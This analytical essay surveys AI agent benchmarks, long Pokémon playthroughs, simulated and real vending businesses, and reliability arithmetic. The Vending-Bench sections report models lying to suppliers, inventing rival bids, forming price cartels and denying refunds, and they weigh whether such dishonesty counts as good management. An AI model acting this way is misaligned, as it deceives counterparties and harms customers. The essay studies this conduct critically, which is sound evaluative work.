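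The Remote Labor Index, released by Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety in October 2025, sets a higher standard. It contains 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video animation and game development. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with a professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. At launch, the best agent, Manus, produced acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects. Most people could not do such projects either, so the low score is better evidence about whether agents can replace professionals than about their everyday competence. Both benchmarks' launch scores are too old to describe agents in late 2026.

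Agents' Last Exam (2026) is a more current test. It has more than 1,000 tasks from experts in 55 professional subfields, according to *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026). Agents work in real software, and graders compare the resulting files with hidden reference solutions. Yuan and colleagues note that only 34% of the public tasks have graphical software as their main tool. An agent can therefore do well mostly by writing code and running commands.

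In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 59.3% on this benchmark, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'*. This may be a partial score, because the highest pass rate Snorkel AI lists for version 1.1 is 46.9%, for Claude Fable 5.2. Alibaba's Qwen 4 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon are within about a point of Claude Fable 5.2.

In November, OpenAI claimed that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Anthropic's Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on the partial score, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Astra was scored on 122 tasks and Fable on 113, because the leaderboard excluded nine tasks on which a fallback model was used. Even full marks on those nine would have raised Fable's average by only about four points, so the exclusion can't account for the whole lead. OpenAI also said its model cost about 5% as much as Fable.

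### Which failures have shrunk

Frontier models can now generally operate a familiar program for a few minutes. Any remaining difficulty is mostly with interfaces that change between one screenshot and the next.

On long tasks, agents now finish more of the work even when they fail. The two scores for a model give its average progress on the tasks it did not finish:

average on unfinished tasks = (partial score − binary completion) / (1 − binary completion)

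This comes to 43% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 60% for the better of the two Opus 5 results. Opus 5 therefore completed more tasks and got further with the rest. Snorkel AI does not break down the newer models' errors, so we can't tell whether they ask more questions, notice more messages or make fewer slips.

Agents still struggle to get every detail of a long job right, especially when the work is specialised. MBABench 2.0, another test on Snorkel AI's site, has 101 expert-written tasks in which agents build financial models in spreadsheets. GPT-6 Astra passed 15.8% of them in OpenAI's coding harness, Codex, but only 7.9% in ChatGPT. The best agent on WorkplaceAgents, which covers a wider range of professional work, passed 21.2%. Many office workers would also struggle to build a financial model, but most would check that the receipts were attached before filing an expense claim.

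## Long video games

A long video game tests whether an agent can pursue a goal through thousands of actions. The agent has to remember what it learned hours earlier, recover from its own mistakes, and do things that become useful only much later, such as picking up a key for a door it has not yet seen. Mistakes matter less than in the office jobs in OSWorld 2.0, where one missed detail makes a task incomplete. A player who loses a battle can usually heal and try again, so even an error-prone agent can finish if it keeps going and someone pays for the run.

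Most of the evidence comes from Pokémon. The player explores towns and caves, catches creatures and trains them to fight. The player earns a badge for defeating each of eight gym leaders, then goes through Victory Road, a cave of boulder puzzles, and fights a final series of battles. A person needs about 25 hours to finish the game. Red and Blue are two versions of the same 1996 game, and FireRed is a 2004 remake.

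### From a failed run to finishing with screenshots

Anthropic began streaming Claude 3.7 Sonnet's attempt at Pokémon Red in early 2025. The model failed to finish the game, even with an overlay that helped it make sense of the pixel art, according to Engadget's *Anthropic's Fable AI brings the capabilities of its unreleased Mythos model*. The table shows later attempts. Its descriptions of the 2025 harnesses come from *The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026).

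| Date | Model and game | Outcome | Help beyond the screen image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Red | Neared the third gym in about 35,000 actions | Location, walkable squares, team data, route finder, knowledge base |
| May 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, Blue | Finished in 406 hours | Positions of objects, map data, code, notepad, route-finding agent |
| August 2025 | GPT-5, Red | Finished in 6,470 steps | Location, team data, tile colours, notepad, a map the model built itself |
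| May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7, Red | Finished | Walkable squares, notes, zoom, saved screenshots |
| By July 2026 | Claude Fable 5, FireRed | Finished | No maps, navigation aids or game data, according to Anthropic |
| By July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, FireRed | Finished | A "vision-only" harness, according to OpenAI |

Gemini finished first partly because its harness did more. In *Continual Harness* (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the project's developers explain that people watched the stream and rewrote the harness as problems appeared. They wrote specialised helpers, including one for boulder puzzles, but in later games they removed these and let the model write its own. Gemini finished a hard version of Pokémon Yellow in August 2025 and Pokémon Crystal that November. In early 2026 it finished Pokémon Blue again with a harness about as limited as Claude's, though Gemini could still write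 programs to find routes.

OpenAI's models also improved quickly. GPT-5 completed Pokémon Red in 6,470 steps, compared with 18,184 for o3, according to TweakTown's *ChatGPT-5 just beat Pokémon Red in record time for an AI*. GPT-5's run took around seven days and o3's took over 15 days, according to TechRadar's *GPT-5 just completed Pokémon Red in a new world-record time*.

Claude's progress was slower but easier to follow, because successive versions played the same game. Claude Opus 4.5 spent about 50,000 steps in one office building and 112,000 in a mansion, and was still in Victory Road after 230,000 steps. Opus 4.6 reached Victory Road in about 30,000 steps, then stayed there for months. Opus 4.7 solved the boulder puzzles there and finished the game.

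The last improvement came only partly from the model. The developer had given Opus 4.7 the zoom and screenshot tools and let it enter more button presses at once, although he had removed a second model that used to check Claude's decisions. Opus 4.7 was also lucky to have thrown away the item that teaches Dig, because earlier versions used that move to escape from caves when they were confused, which reset the puzzles.

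The amount of help changed more in the FireRed results. Anthropic says that earlier Claude models struggled with the game even with additional tools, but that Fable 5 finished it with a "minimal, vision-only harness". Anthropic released a time-lapse video but not the harness, the cost or the number of attempts. OpenAI points to a public stream of GPT-5.6 Sol's run.

### Why hours, steps and button presses don't compare

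A step is usually one decision by the model, but a decision can contain any number of button presses. Suppose the player has to walk five squares and then press A three times to get through a conversation. A harness that accepts one button at a time records eight steps, while one that accepts lists of buttons or has a route finder may record two. GPT-5's 6,470 steps therefore don't show that it played more efficiently than a Claude model that took 30,000. Even the step counts of Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 aren't fully comparable, because Opus 4.7 could enter longer sequences.

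Hours also don't reliably measure how well a model plays. The streamed runs froze the game while the model was thinking, so Gemini's 406 hours depend heavily on how fast the model produced text and how often it called other tools.

Counting button presses gives the same total whether an agent sends them in one long list or several short ones. However, an agent that knows which squares are walkable will waste fewer presses than one that has to find out by bumping into walls. The games also differ in length and difficulty, so comparing press counts is fair only when agents play the same part of the same game with the same information.

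### The PokéAgent Challenge

Karten and colleagues organised a competition to provide such a comparison. It ran in the second half of 2025 as part of NeurIPS, a large AI conference. In its speedrunning track, agents played Pokémon Emerald from the start to the first gym leader, passing 15 milestones. The game kept running while they thought. Of the 22 teams with valid entries, six finished.

| Player | Kind of player | Time |
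|---|---|---|
| Best human speedrunner | Person | 18 min |
| Heatz | Neural network trained for the route | 40 min |
| Hamburg PokéRunners | Neural networks trained for the route | 1 h 15 min |
| Average human player | Person | 1 h 22 min |
| Anthonys | Language model with a route finder | 1 h 29 min |
| Deepest | Gemini 2.5 Flash with a guidebook | 2 h 4 min |
| Organisers' agent | Gemini 3 Flash | about 2 h 24 min |
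| Organisers' agent | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6 h 25 min to 20 h 45 min |

Only agents trained for this route beat the average person. Heatz had a language model divide the task into subgoals and write a program for each, then trained neural networks to imitate the programs and improved the networks through trial and error. The resulting agent played one hour of one game very well, which is skill rather than generality in Chollet's sense.

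The ranking would have been different if the organisers had counted steps. Deepest finished fifth by time but needed only 649 steps, compared with 1,608 for Heatz.

Language models without a harness made essentially no progress. They wandered, repeated failed actions or got stuck in conversations. Coding harnesses such as Claude Code also lost track of where they were in the game. Karten and colleagues conclude that a harness with modules for perception, memory, planning and action is necessary for any progress. The FireRed runs suggest that newer models need much less of a harness. They still need memory, because no model could fit a whole playthrough into its context window.

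In the competition's other track, agents fought two-player battles in which each side hides part of its team. The top entrants all used search or trained specialist models rather than language models. The organisers compared 16 language models' battle results with their scores on other benchmarks. Two underlying factors explained 91% of the variation in the other benchmark scores but only 27% of the variation in battle results.

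The correlation between battling and the other benchmarks averaged 0.45, ignoring direction, and the highest was 0.77. The paper's description of battling as "nearly orthogonal" (almost unrelated) to standard tests is therefore too strong. Models that do well on other benchmarks may well tend to battle better, but their scores on those benchmarks are a poor guide to how much better.

### A harness that the model improves

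*Continual Harness* tests whether a model can do the work that people did for Gemini in 2025. The agent starts with the screen image, a text map of nearby squares and the buttons. At regular intervals, the same model reads a record of its recent play, looks for problems such as walking in circles, and edits the harness's instructions, helper agents, reusable programs and stored memories. The game then continues from the same point.

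Karten and colleagues tested the method with three sizes of Google's Gemini 3 model on the first 31 milestones of Emerald, which end at the third gym. The table gives the median share of milestones reached and the median cost.

| Model | Minimal harness | Self-improving harness |
|---|---|---|
| Pro | 98% for $215 | 100% for $130 |
| Flash | 77% for $30 | 80% for $42, starting from an earlier run's harness |
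| Flash-Lite | 20% for $11 | 3% to 13%, at similar or higher cost |

For the strongest model, the main benefit was lower cost, since it could already pass nearly all the milestones with the minimal harness. The weakest model did worse when it had to maintain its own tools, which limits how far self-improvement can compensate for a weak model. The models also had a text map taken from the game's memory, so these results don't show what they could do from images alone.

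The agents did learn some things during play. Routes from their best navigation programs were at first nearly 50% longer than the shortest possible routes. Early in the run, that excess fell below 10% as the model found and fixed faults in its programs.

But the agents never ran most of the programs they had written, and they looked up few of their stored memories. When agents playing Pokémon Red inherited a harness from a successful run and kept editing it, they mostly stopped using its helpers. They wrote new ones without debugging them, and their progress suffered.

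Another experiment trained an open model, Gemma-4, as it played Red, with a stronger Gemini model correcting the parts it played badly. Gemma-4 passed new milestones over successive rounds of training, while the untrained version passed none. The paper plots only the runs that advanced, so it doesn't show how often the method works. Much of what Gemma-4 learned may also have come from the stronger model rather than from its own experience.

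### How the agents went wrong

The longest loops came from beliefs that the agent never tested properly. In August 2025, a Gemini agent playing Pokémon Yellow tried to fly to the Power Plant, which is not a possible destination. It wrote a tool to work the menu but called it in the wrong format, so the harness ignored the tool and pressed Down. The agent assumed the tool was working and sent the same command 842 times. In its reasoning, it described itself as "mindful of confirmation bias". After 1,003 turns and about three and a half hours, the cursor had gone through every destination, and the agent decided to walk.

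Newer models escape some of these loops sooner. In a lighthouse in Pokémon Crystal, the way forward is to fall through a hole in the floor. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept acting on wrong assumptions there and spent 16,403 turns before earning the next badge. Gemini 3 Pro, in the same harness, also treated the holes as dangerous, but it tried one after the safer options failed.

Misreading the screen caused other failures. Opus 4.7 mistook a locked door for a conveyor belt, so it couldn't work out where to use its key. It still walked into objects to find out whether they were solid. Viewers disagree about why Opus 4.6 got stuck in Victory Road, where the player must push boulders onto switches in the floor. Some thought the model couldn't see the switches. Others noticed that it sometimes described them but dismissed them as decoration, which would be a failure of reasoning. At one point the model wrote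 down what a switch looked like, and the note helped with later puzzles until the model deleted it while tidying its memory.

Notes can also preserve a mistake in a model's reasoning that might otherwise disappear when the harness clears old messages, and the mistake can then come back on every turn. One small model wrote that all movement directions failed, then relied on the note instead of the screen for more than 1,800 turns. In the mansion, where switches open and close barriers, Opus 4.5 recorded wrong conclusions about what each switch did and then relied on them.

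Sometimes the agent saw an item but didn't realise it would need it. Opus 4.5 spent weeks in the office building because it thought items on the floor were worthless, and one of them was the key card it was looking for. In the Safari Zone it ignored the Gold Teeth, even though it had mentioned them earlier. The player trades them for the ability to push boulders, which is needed to get through Victory Road. Much later, Opus 4.5 realised what it was missing, and it recovered from this planning failure because its notes led it back quickly.

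Karten and colleagues report that model families tended to fail in different ways. Claude models followed false information for long periods, Gemini models switched between conflicting goals, and GPT models stuck to poor plans for hours or days. Some of these differences may come from the harnesses, since the best-known runs used a different one for each family.

### Recalling a game and learning one

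Models learned from detailed, published Pokémon walkthroughs in training. In 2025, Gemini got past one city because it remembered that the exit was behind a tree the player can cut down. Recall can also mislead, as when Claude models confused two kinds of building because they remembered the roof colours from later Pokémon games rather than those in the version they were playing.

The clearest evidence of recall comes from one person's attempt to reproduce Anthropic's FireRed result. In *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased* (Hu, 2026), Fable 5 received one screenshot and its own notes on each turn, and could press buttons or rewrite the notes. The harness summarized the conversation every 20 turns. The game was a Chinese translation, and it kept running while the model was thinking. Fable 5 won the first badge after 1,785 turns, at a cost of $65.40. This supports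 the claim that the model can play from images, but the run stopped at 2,000 turns, so it didn't test whether the model could finish the game.

Hu then read the model's reasoning. At turn 78, Fable 5 wrote in its notes that it should fetch "Oak's Parcel" from a shop in the next city and take it back to Professor Oak. The item first appeared in the game at turn 219. Despite instructions not to rely on its memory of Pokémon games, the model had recalled the plot. It also used English place names while reading a Chinese screen.

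A walkthrough gives the model the sequence of goals, and working out that sequence is one of the main things a long game is meant to test. Fable 5 still had to navigate, fight and manage its team, because a walkthrough doesn't show which squares on the screen are walls or whether the last button press worked. Finishing a famous game is therefore better evidence of persistence and error recovery than of long-range planning.

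Hu also tried Pokémon Crystal, which Fable 5 seemed to remember in less detail. In 763 turns, including restarts, it failed three times to cross one early route. This fits the idea that recall matters, but one failed session can't rule out that the route is harder to read from images.

For a stronger test, Hu chose Pokémon Team Rocket Edition, a fan-made game released in January 2026 that probably barely appeared in the training data. *The Brave Wanderer* (Hu, 2026) compares the two runs, which used the same model and harness and lasted 2,000 turns each.

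| Measure | FireRed | Team Rocket Edition |
|---|---|---|
| Progress | First badge and part of the next route | Middle of the first mission |
| Hu's estimate of equivalent human play | 2.5 to 3 hours | 40 to 60 minutes |
| Cost | $73.50 | $113.44 |
| Output tokens | 513,000 | 921,000 |
| Times the model wrote "blocked" | 264 | 905 |
| Records of repeated dialogue | 6 | 34 |
| Repeated screens | 8% | 11% |

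Fable 5 did learn in the unfamiliar game. After losing to another character, it wrote a plan for a rematch, trained its team and won. It also worked out which colour of water it could cross. Its main weakness was navigation. At turn 456 it stood in front of a Pokémon Center, a building where players heal their team. A character later sent it to that building, but it never connected the request with the place it had seen, and near the end of the run it was still guessing where the building was.

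The threefold difference in progress comes from single runs by one person, and the fan-made game opens in a maze that is harder than FireRed's first town, so the difference is not a reliable measure of how much a memorized walkthrough helps. Hu acknowledges this and plans to test the model on FireRed with a rearranged map. The fan-made game also reuses FireRed's rules and some of its locations, so a completely new game could be harder still.

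### Randomized games

A model can't memorize an exact route through a game that changes each time. OpenAI cites a demonstration by Ethan Mollick in which GPT-5.6 Sol completed a randomized daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game in which the player builds a deck while climbing a tower. The model ran in Codex and operated the game through the computer. The game came out after the model's knowledge cutoff, so the model can't have learned a guide to it in training.

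This is good evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol can play well without a memorized solution, but it is one success, and OpenAI doesn't report how many attempts failed. The model may also have known the first Slay the Spire, which has similar rules. The result is consistent with Fable 5's difficulties in the fan-made Pokémon game, because a card game requires little navigation and a single challenge is much shorter than a Pokémon playthrough.

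NetHack is a very long game that generates a new dungeon for each playthrough. Players have documented its rules and monsters thoroughly, so a model can recall how the game works but not where the stairs are. Fox and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 a searchable log, which improved its play considerably, but the model still left most of the game unfinished.

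## Running a business, simulated and real

Long-term coherence is an agent's ability to pursue a goal, keep accurate records and follow a consistent policy over months of work. Running a small shop is a good test of this because each task, such as ordering drinks or setting a price, is easy, but the tasks depend on one another for as long as the shop is open. In early 2025, AI agents running a simulated vending machine often failed within weeks. By September 2026, the best agents could run one profitably for a simulated year, although some of them lied to their suppliers. There is much less evidence about how well current models run real shops.

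### A simulated vending machine

Backlund and Petersson (2025), in *Vending-Bench*, introduced the best-known test of this kind. They founded Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents.

The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for the machine. It searches the web for wholesalers and emails them to ask about products and prices. A language model writes the replies, using information about the real companies. To place an order, the agent emails the supplier with the products, quantities, delivery address and an account number to charge. The goods reach a storage room a few days later. The agent then tells a second agent, which stands in for a human worker, to fill the machine, set prices or collect the cash.

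The simulation uses a formula to calculate how much customers buy. For each product, a language model sets a normal price, the usual sales at that price, and how sharply sales fall as the price rises. The simulation then adjusts sales for the day of the week, the season, the weather and the variety of products on offer.

A run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent can't pay the daily fee for ten days in a row. The score is the agent's net worth, which is its cash plus its unsold stock at wholesale cost. Suppose an agent spends $100 of its $500 on drinks and sells half of them for $90. Leaving aside the daily fee, it has $490 in cash and $50 in stock, so its net worth is $540.

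Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged $2,218 over five runs, and OpenAI's o3-mini averaged $907. One person, who started with no knowledge of the task, played for five hours and reached $844. This is weak evidence that Sonnet was the better manager, because the person's five hours covered only 67 simulated days, while Sonnet kept selling for 102 days on average. Sonnet also tended to hoard stock. In its best run, it ordered new products when it could have refilled the machine from storage. Only one of the ten runs by Sonnet and o3-mini ended with more than $500 in cash.

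### How the early agents collapsed

Most collapses began with a misunderstanding about a delivery. After placing an order, the agent received an email with an expected arrival date. On the morning of that date, it assumed the goods had arrived and told the second agent to fill the machine. But the goods could arrive later that day, so the second agent reported an error. Waiting would have solved the problem, but the agents looked for a more serious explanation.

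In its shortest run, Sonnet also wrongly believed that ten days without sales would end the simulation, and it announced that it had closed the business. When the simulation kept charging the $2 fee, it wrote an email to the FBI reporting a cybercrime. It then answered every prompt to continue by stating that the business no longer existed, although Sonnet still had $476.

Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its storage once, before an order had arrived, and concluded that the supplier had cheated it. It wrote to the supplier every day threatening legal action, and shortened its deadline from 30 days to one second. An o3-mini agent started describing its tool calls in words instead of making them, and achieved nothing for about 1,300 messages. A few agents recovered, including Gemini 2.0 Flash, which gave up for hundreds of messages, then noticed the date on a delivery email and restocked the machine.

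Backlund and Petersson concluded that limited memory did not cause the agents' breakdowns. Each agent could see only the last 30,000 tokens of its history, though it could also save notes. If a full memory had caused the collapses, sales should have stopped around the time the memory filled, but across nine models the correlation between the two dates was only 0.167. Sonnet's memory was full by day 51 on average, about seven weeks before its sales stopped. In a separate experiment with GPT-4o mini, agents with larger memories did worse.

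Their evidence counts only against the idea that agents fail because the text in front of them keeps growing, since the text stops growing once the memory is full. Forgetting could still be a cause, because the agent then starts losing its oldest messages, and the effects could take weeks to appear. Changing how a harness handled old messages did help models on ARC-AGI-3. The mistakes about deliveries are harder to blame on forgetting, because the agent had usually received the relevant email only a few days earlier.

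### Harder suppliers and higher balances

Andon Labs released a second version, *Vending-Bench 2*, in November 2025 and made the business harder to run. Some suppliers now quote unreasonable prices, or attract the agent with one offer and then switch to a worse one. Even honest suppliers expect to bargain. Deliveries can be late, reliable suppliers can go out of business, and customers can demand refunds. The agent has better tools for notes and reminders, and it runs the machine for a year unless it goes bankrupt first. Its score is its bank balance at the end, so unsold stock doesn't count.

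The table shows how the best average balance rose. The first figure comes from Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*, and the others from Andon Labs' leaderboard.

| Date | Model | Average final balance |
|---|---|---|
| By February 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro | just under $5,500 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 |
| By May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 |
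| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 |

OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol had the second-highest score in late September, $14,428, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). A simulated year with it cost $104 in fees, compared with $810 for Astra. Newer models don't always earn more. Claude Opus 5.5 made $9,235, less than Opus 5. Claude Fable 5.1 made $5,422, although it was among the better models at the long office jobs in OSWorld 2.0.

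The top models tend to use their tools at a steady rate all year, and Andon Labs sees no sign of their performance declining. So in this simulation, the best models now mostly avoid the collapses seen in early 2025.

The models may still be far from the best possible result. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 in a year, roughly four times Astra's balance. That is about $173 a day from one machine, compared with about $41 for Astra. Epoch AI infers that even the top models achieve only a small fraction of skilled human performance. But Andon Labs calculated the estimate without having people play. It is useful as a rough ceiling, but it doesn't show that a typical person, or even a skilled one, would beat the models.

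### Twenty machines and a stock-control program

Andon Labs designs, runs and reports its own tests, so an independent test is a useful check. *AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) puts an agent in charge of 20 simulated vending machines for 180 days, with demand modelled on a vending company's sales records. The agent starts with 40,000 yuan and chooses among 1,372 products. Orders take three days to reach a shared warehouse, and sending someone to a machine costs 35 yuan. Product costs are fixed, so the agent has no suppliers to bargain with or deceive.

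The researchers compared five models with a conventional stock-control program that estimates demand from the previous 30 days, restocks the machines weekly and tests price changes.

| Manager | Average final net assets (yuan) |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309,000 |
| Stock-control program | 211,000 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148,000 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 134,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103,000 |
| Kimi K3 | 92,000 |

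All 15 model runs ended with more than the starting capital. Shi and colleagues give examples of mistakes by models that lost to the program, but do not show how common these mistakes were or how much they hurt results. On day 163 of one run, GLM-5.3-Flash tried four times to send four units of a product to a machine when the warehouse had only three. It corrected the mistake, then made the same four requests on day 168. Kimi K3 ordered the same bundle of 21 products six times, though it already had 2,158 units of one of them. DeepSeek's model paid for a visit to a campus machine just to add four units, although the machine had earned only about 5 yuan since the previous day's visit.

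The agents also showed little sign of learning to run the business better. In 13 of the 15 runs, their assets grew more slowly near the end than near the beginning. Changes in the weather, holidays and stock may have contributed, so Shi and colleagues do not treat this as proof that the agents failed to learn.

These results come from three runs per model in one simulated world, and the five models do not include GPT-6 Astra. Losing to the program is not evidence of a generality gap, because an ordinary person might also lose to it. The program applies established methods of inventory management that most people have never learned. GPT-6.1 Sol's win can't be due to deceiving suppliers, so at least one recent model can manage stock well by honest means.

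### Competition between agents

In Vending-Bench Arena, a competitive version of Vending-Bench 2, several agents run vending machines at the same location. They can email one another, trade and send money, but each is scored separately. A round in July 2026 included Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. The agents knew their rivals were AIs but saw them only under human pseudonyms.

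GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Opus 5 broke 11 agreements and tried to set itself up as a wholesaler, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke two agreements and Kimi K3 broke one. Some of the broken agreements were probably deals to keep prices high, and breaking those benefits customers.

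Opus 5 averaged $11,182 when it ran a machine alone, but Vending Times and TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* both give that figure as its average balance in this competition. In the July round it finished with about $7,000, behind GPT-5.6 Sol's $7,400 and ahead of Kimi K3's $3,200, according to the Japanese site TechFeed. Opus 5 therefore came second in the round where it broke the most agreements, and it did not set its record by breaking them.

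TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 also invented rival bids to pressure suppliers and ignored complaints that should have led to refunds. By Andon Labs' count, it proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its arena games. Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered collusion about thirty times in September and rejected it each time, but it still lied to suppliers.

In one solo run, Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for each soda. After its supplier refused to lower the price to $1.00, it told a competing supplier that it was already paying $1.00, and the new supplier matched that price. Andon Labs calls a false statement a lie only if the model had the true figure in its context window or its reasoning shows that it made the number up. Otherwise, the model may have misremembered the figure.

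### Whether a dishonest record counts as good management

There is a reasonable case that it does. The system prompt tells the agent that only its bank balance at the end of the year will count. To lie profitably, an agent has to know its real costs and choose believable false ones. Keeping this up for a year also takes the long-term coherence that the benchmark is meant to test. Some human buyers bluff about competing offers too, and their employers may not object.

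The argument against judging performance by the balance is that it omits much of what misconduct would cost a real company. A wholesaler that discovers a lie may refuse further orders. Price-fixing can lead to fines, and customers who can't get a refund may complain publicly or stop buying. An owner judging a manager would count these losses, even if they came the following year. A high balance may therefore partly reflect how easily the simulated suppliers believe an invented quote.

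It is unclear how much lying adds to the balances. GPT-6 Astra has the highest score, and Andon Labs says it never lied. Grok 4.7 lied to suppliers and rivals and refused most refunds, but earned about $5,000 less than Astra. Lying is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a high score, though it may still help a particular model. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 behaved better but earned less than earlier Claude models. The company's *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that deceptive bargaining returned with the later Fable 5. In other Andon Labs simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs. These models differ in many ways besides honesty, so a better test would run the same model with and without an instruction to deal honestly.

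A balance earned partly by lying is still good evidence of whether an agent can pursue a goal for a simulated year. But a company deciding whether it could put the agent in charge would also need a record of how the agent earned that balance.

### Project Vend and its customers

In the spring of 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a real self-service shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month (Anthropic, *Project Vend*, 2025). The shop was a refrigerator with some baskets and an iPad for payment. The model, under the name Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers, who were Anthropic employees, over Slack. Andon Labs' staff restocked the shop and acted as the wholesaler.

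Claudius did some things well. It quickly found suppliers of a Dutch chocolate milk that a customer wanted, and it refused requests for harmful items. But it lost money. After an employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, others wanted metal cubes too, and Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost and sold them at a loss. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that sells online for $15, it only promised to keep the request in mind. For a time it told customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist.

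Customers also talked Claudius into discounts and free items. One employee questioned the point of a 25% staff discount when almost all customers were staff. Claudius agreed and announced a plan to abolish discount codes, but was offering them again within days.

On 31 March, Claudius described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist. The next morning it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. It returned to normal after attributing the confusion to an April Fool's joke. Anthropic does not know what caused the episode.

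Claudius's discounts, gifts and loss-making special orders for real customers could not have happened in the original Vending-Bench, where a formula simulated the customers and they could not ask for anything. The invented payment account and the identity episode are more like the simulated collapses, in which agents also acted on false beliefs. Anthropic suspects that training Claude to be a helpful assistant made it too willing to agree to requests. It also blames poor tools and memory, and expected that improving them would fix many of the mistakes.

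In the later simulations, models have often made the opposite mistake and denied customers refunds. The models and their instructions differed from those in the real business, so this doesn't show that real customers make an agent more generous. But an agent's treatment of simulated customers is a poor guide to how it will treat people who can argue with it. Anthropic's employees were also unusual customers, because they immediately tried to make Claudius misbehave.

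### The second phase and later shops

After the first phase, Andon Labs gave Claudius more advanced tools, which made it more reliable, according to Anthropic. The second phase also used newer Claude models and added an agent to supervise Claudius as chief executive. Because these changes were made together, the improvement can't be attributed to any one of them.

The improved setup was still vulnerable. In December 2025, Anthropic and Wall Street Journal journalists tested a similar pair of agents, one running a vending kiosk and the other acting as its chief executive. Futurism reported that the kiosk agent, which had $1,000 to spend, ordered a PlayStation 5, bottles of wine and a live fish, and ruined the business even though the second agent was in charge.

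Andon Labs had installed seven vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies by August 2025, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). The agents running them made all the business decisions and could pay Andon Labs for help with physical work. The company has since moved on to larger businesses. In 2026, it opened Andon Market, a San Francisco shop that sells snacks, candles and books, and it also lists a café among its real-world projects.

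A Claude-based agent called Luna manages Andon Market and its two human employees, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). Andon Labs signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave Luna $100,000 and a company credit card. Rent alone would use up the $100,000 in just over 13 months. The founders opened the shop to find out what Luna can't handle, not to maximize profit, so the shop's earnings would not be directly comparable with a Vending-Bench 2 balance.

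A model's honesty in the simulation may not predict its honesty in a real business either. According to Vending Times, Petersson says it is unclear whether the models recognise that they are in an experiment. A model might lie in the simulation because it treats it as a game, yet deal fairly with a real wholesaler. It might also behave better in the simulation than in a real shop if it suspects a test.

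## Succeeding once and succeeding every time

An owner who lets an agent run a shop needs it to order the right stock every week. Ability is whether a model can do a task at all, while reliability is how consistently it succeeds when it repeats the task or attempts a close variant. Cognitive scientists similarly distinguish competence, an underlying capacity, from performance, which is how that capacity shows on a particular occasion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies this distinction to AI and holds that a single success or failure cannot prove that a model has or lacks a capacity. A child, for example, may fail a test about other people's beliefs because she misunderstood the wording of the question.

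### Two ways of counting attempts

Suppose a model attempts a task k times. Pass@k is the chance that at least one attempt succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

With a single attempt the two are equal. They separate quickly as k grows, but how far depends on where the failures fall. Here are two invented models that both average 90% on a test:

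| Model | One attempt | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right nine times in ten on every question | 90% | 99.999% | 59% |
| Always right on 90% of the questions, always wrong on the rest | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The first model can answer every question, but not reliably, while the second always fails the same tenth of the questions and always gets the rest right. They would get the same score on an ordinary benchmark, but they need different remedies, because trying again helps only the first.

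### Long jobs

Small error rates matter most in long tasks, where a difference too small to notice in a short test can determine whether an agent is useful. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 tool calls per task in OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of office workflows. If each call were an independent step and a single error ruined the task, a model that got 99% of its steps right would finish 0.99^318 of its tasks, or about 4%. At 99.9% per step, it would finish about 73%.

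Real agents depart from this arithmetic because they can fix their mistakes. Suppose the model still makes a mistake on 1% of its steps but notices and fixes nine out of ten. Only 0.1% of its steps then leave an uncorrected mistake, and its success rate is back at 73%.

Some long tasks are very forgiving in this way. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, spent five months building a simulated company network as a hacking test and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, with a median run of about 15 hours, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A model that a single slip could defeat would hardly have managed this. An intruder who fails at one door can usually try another, whereas an office worker who submits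 the wrong form may not get a second chance. (Twelve successes don't prove perfect reliability, however. A model with a true success rate of 78% would have about a one in twenty chance of the same record.)

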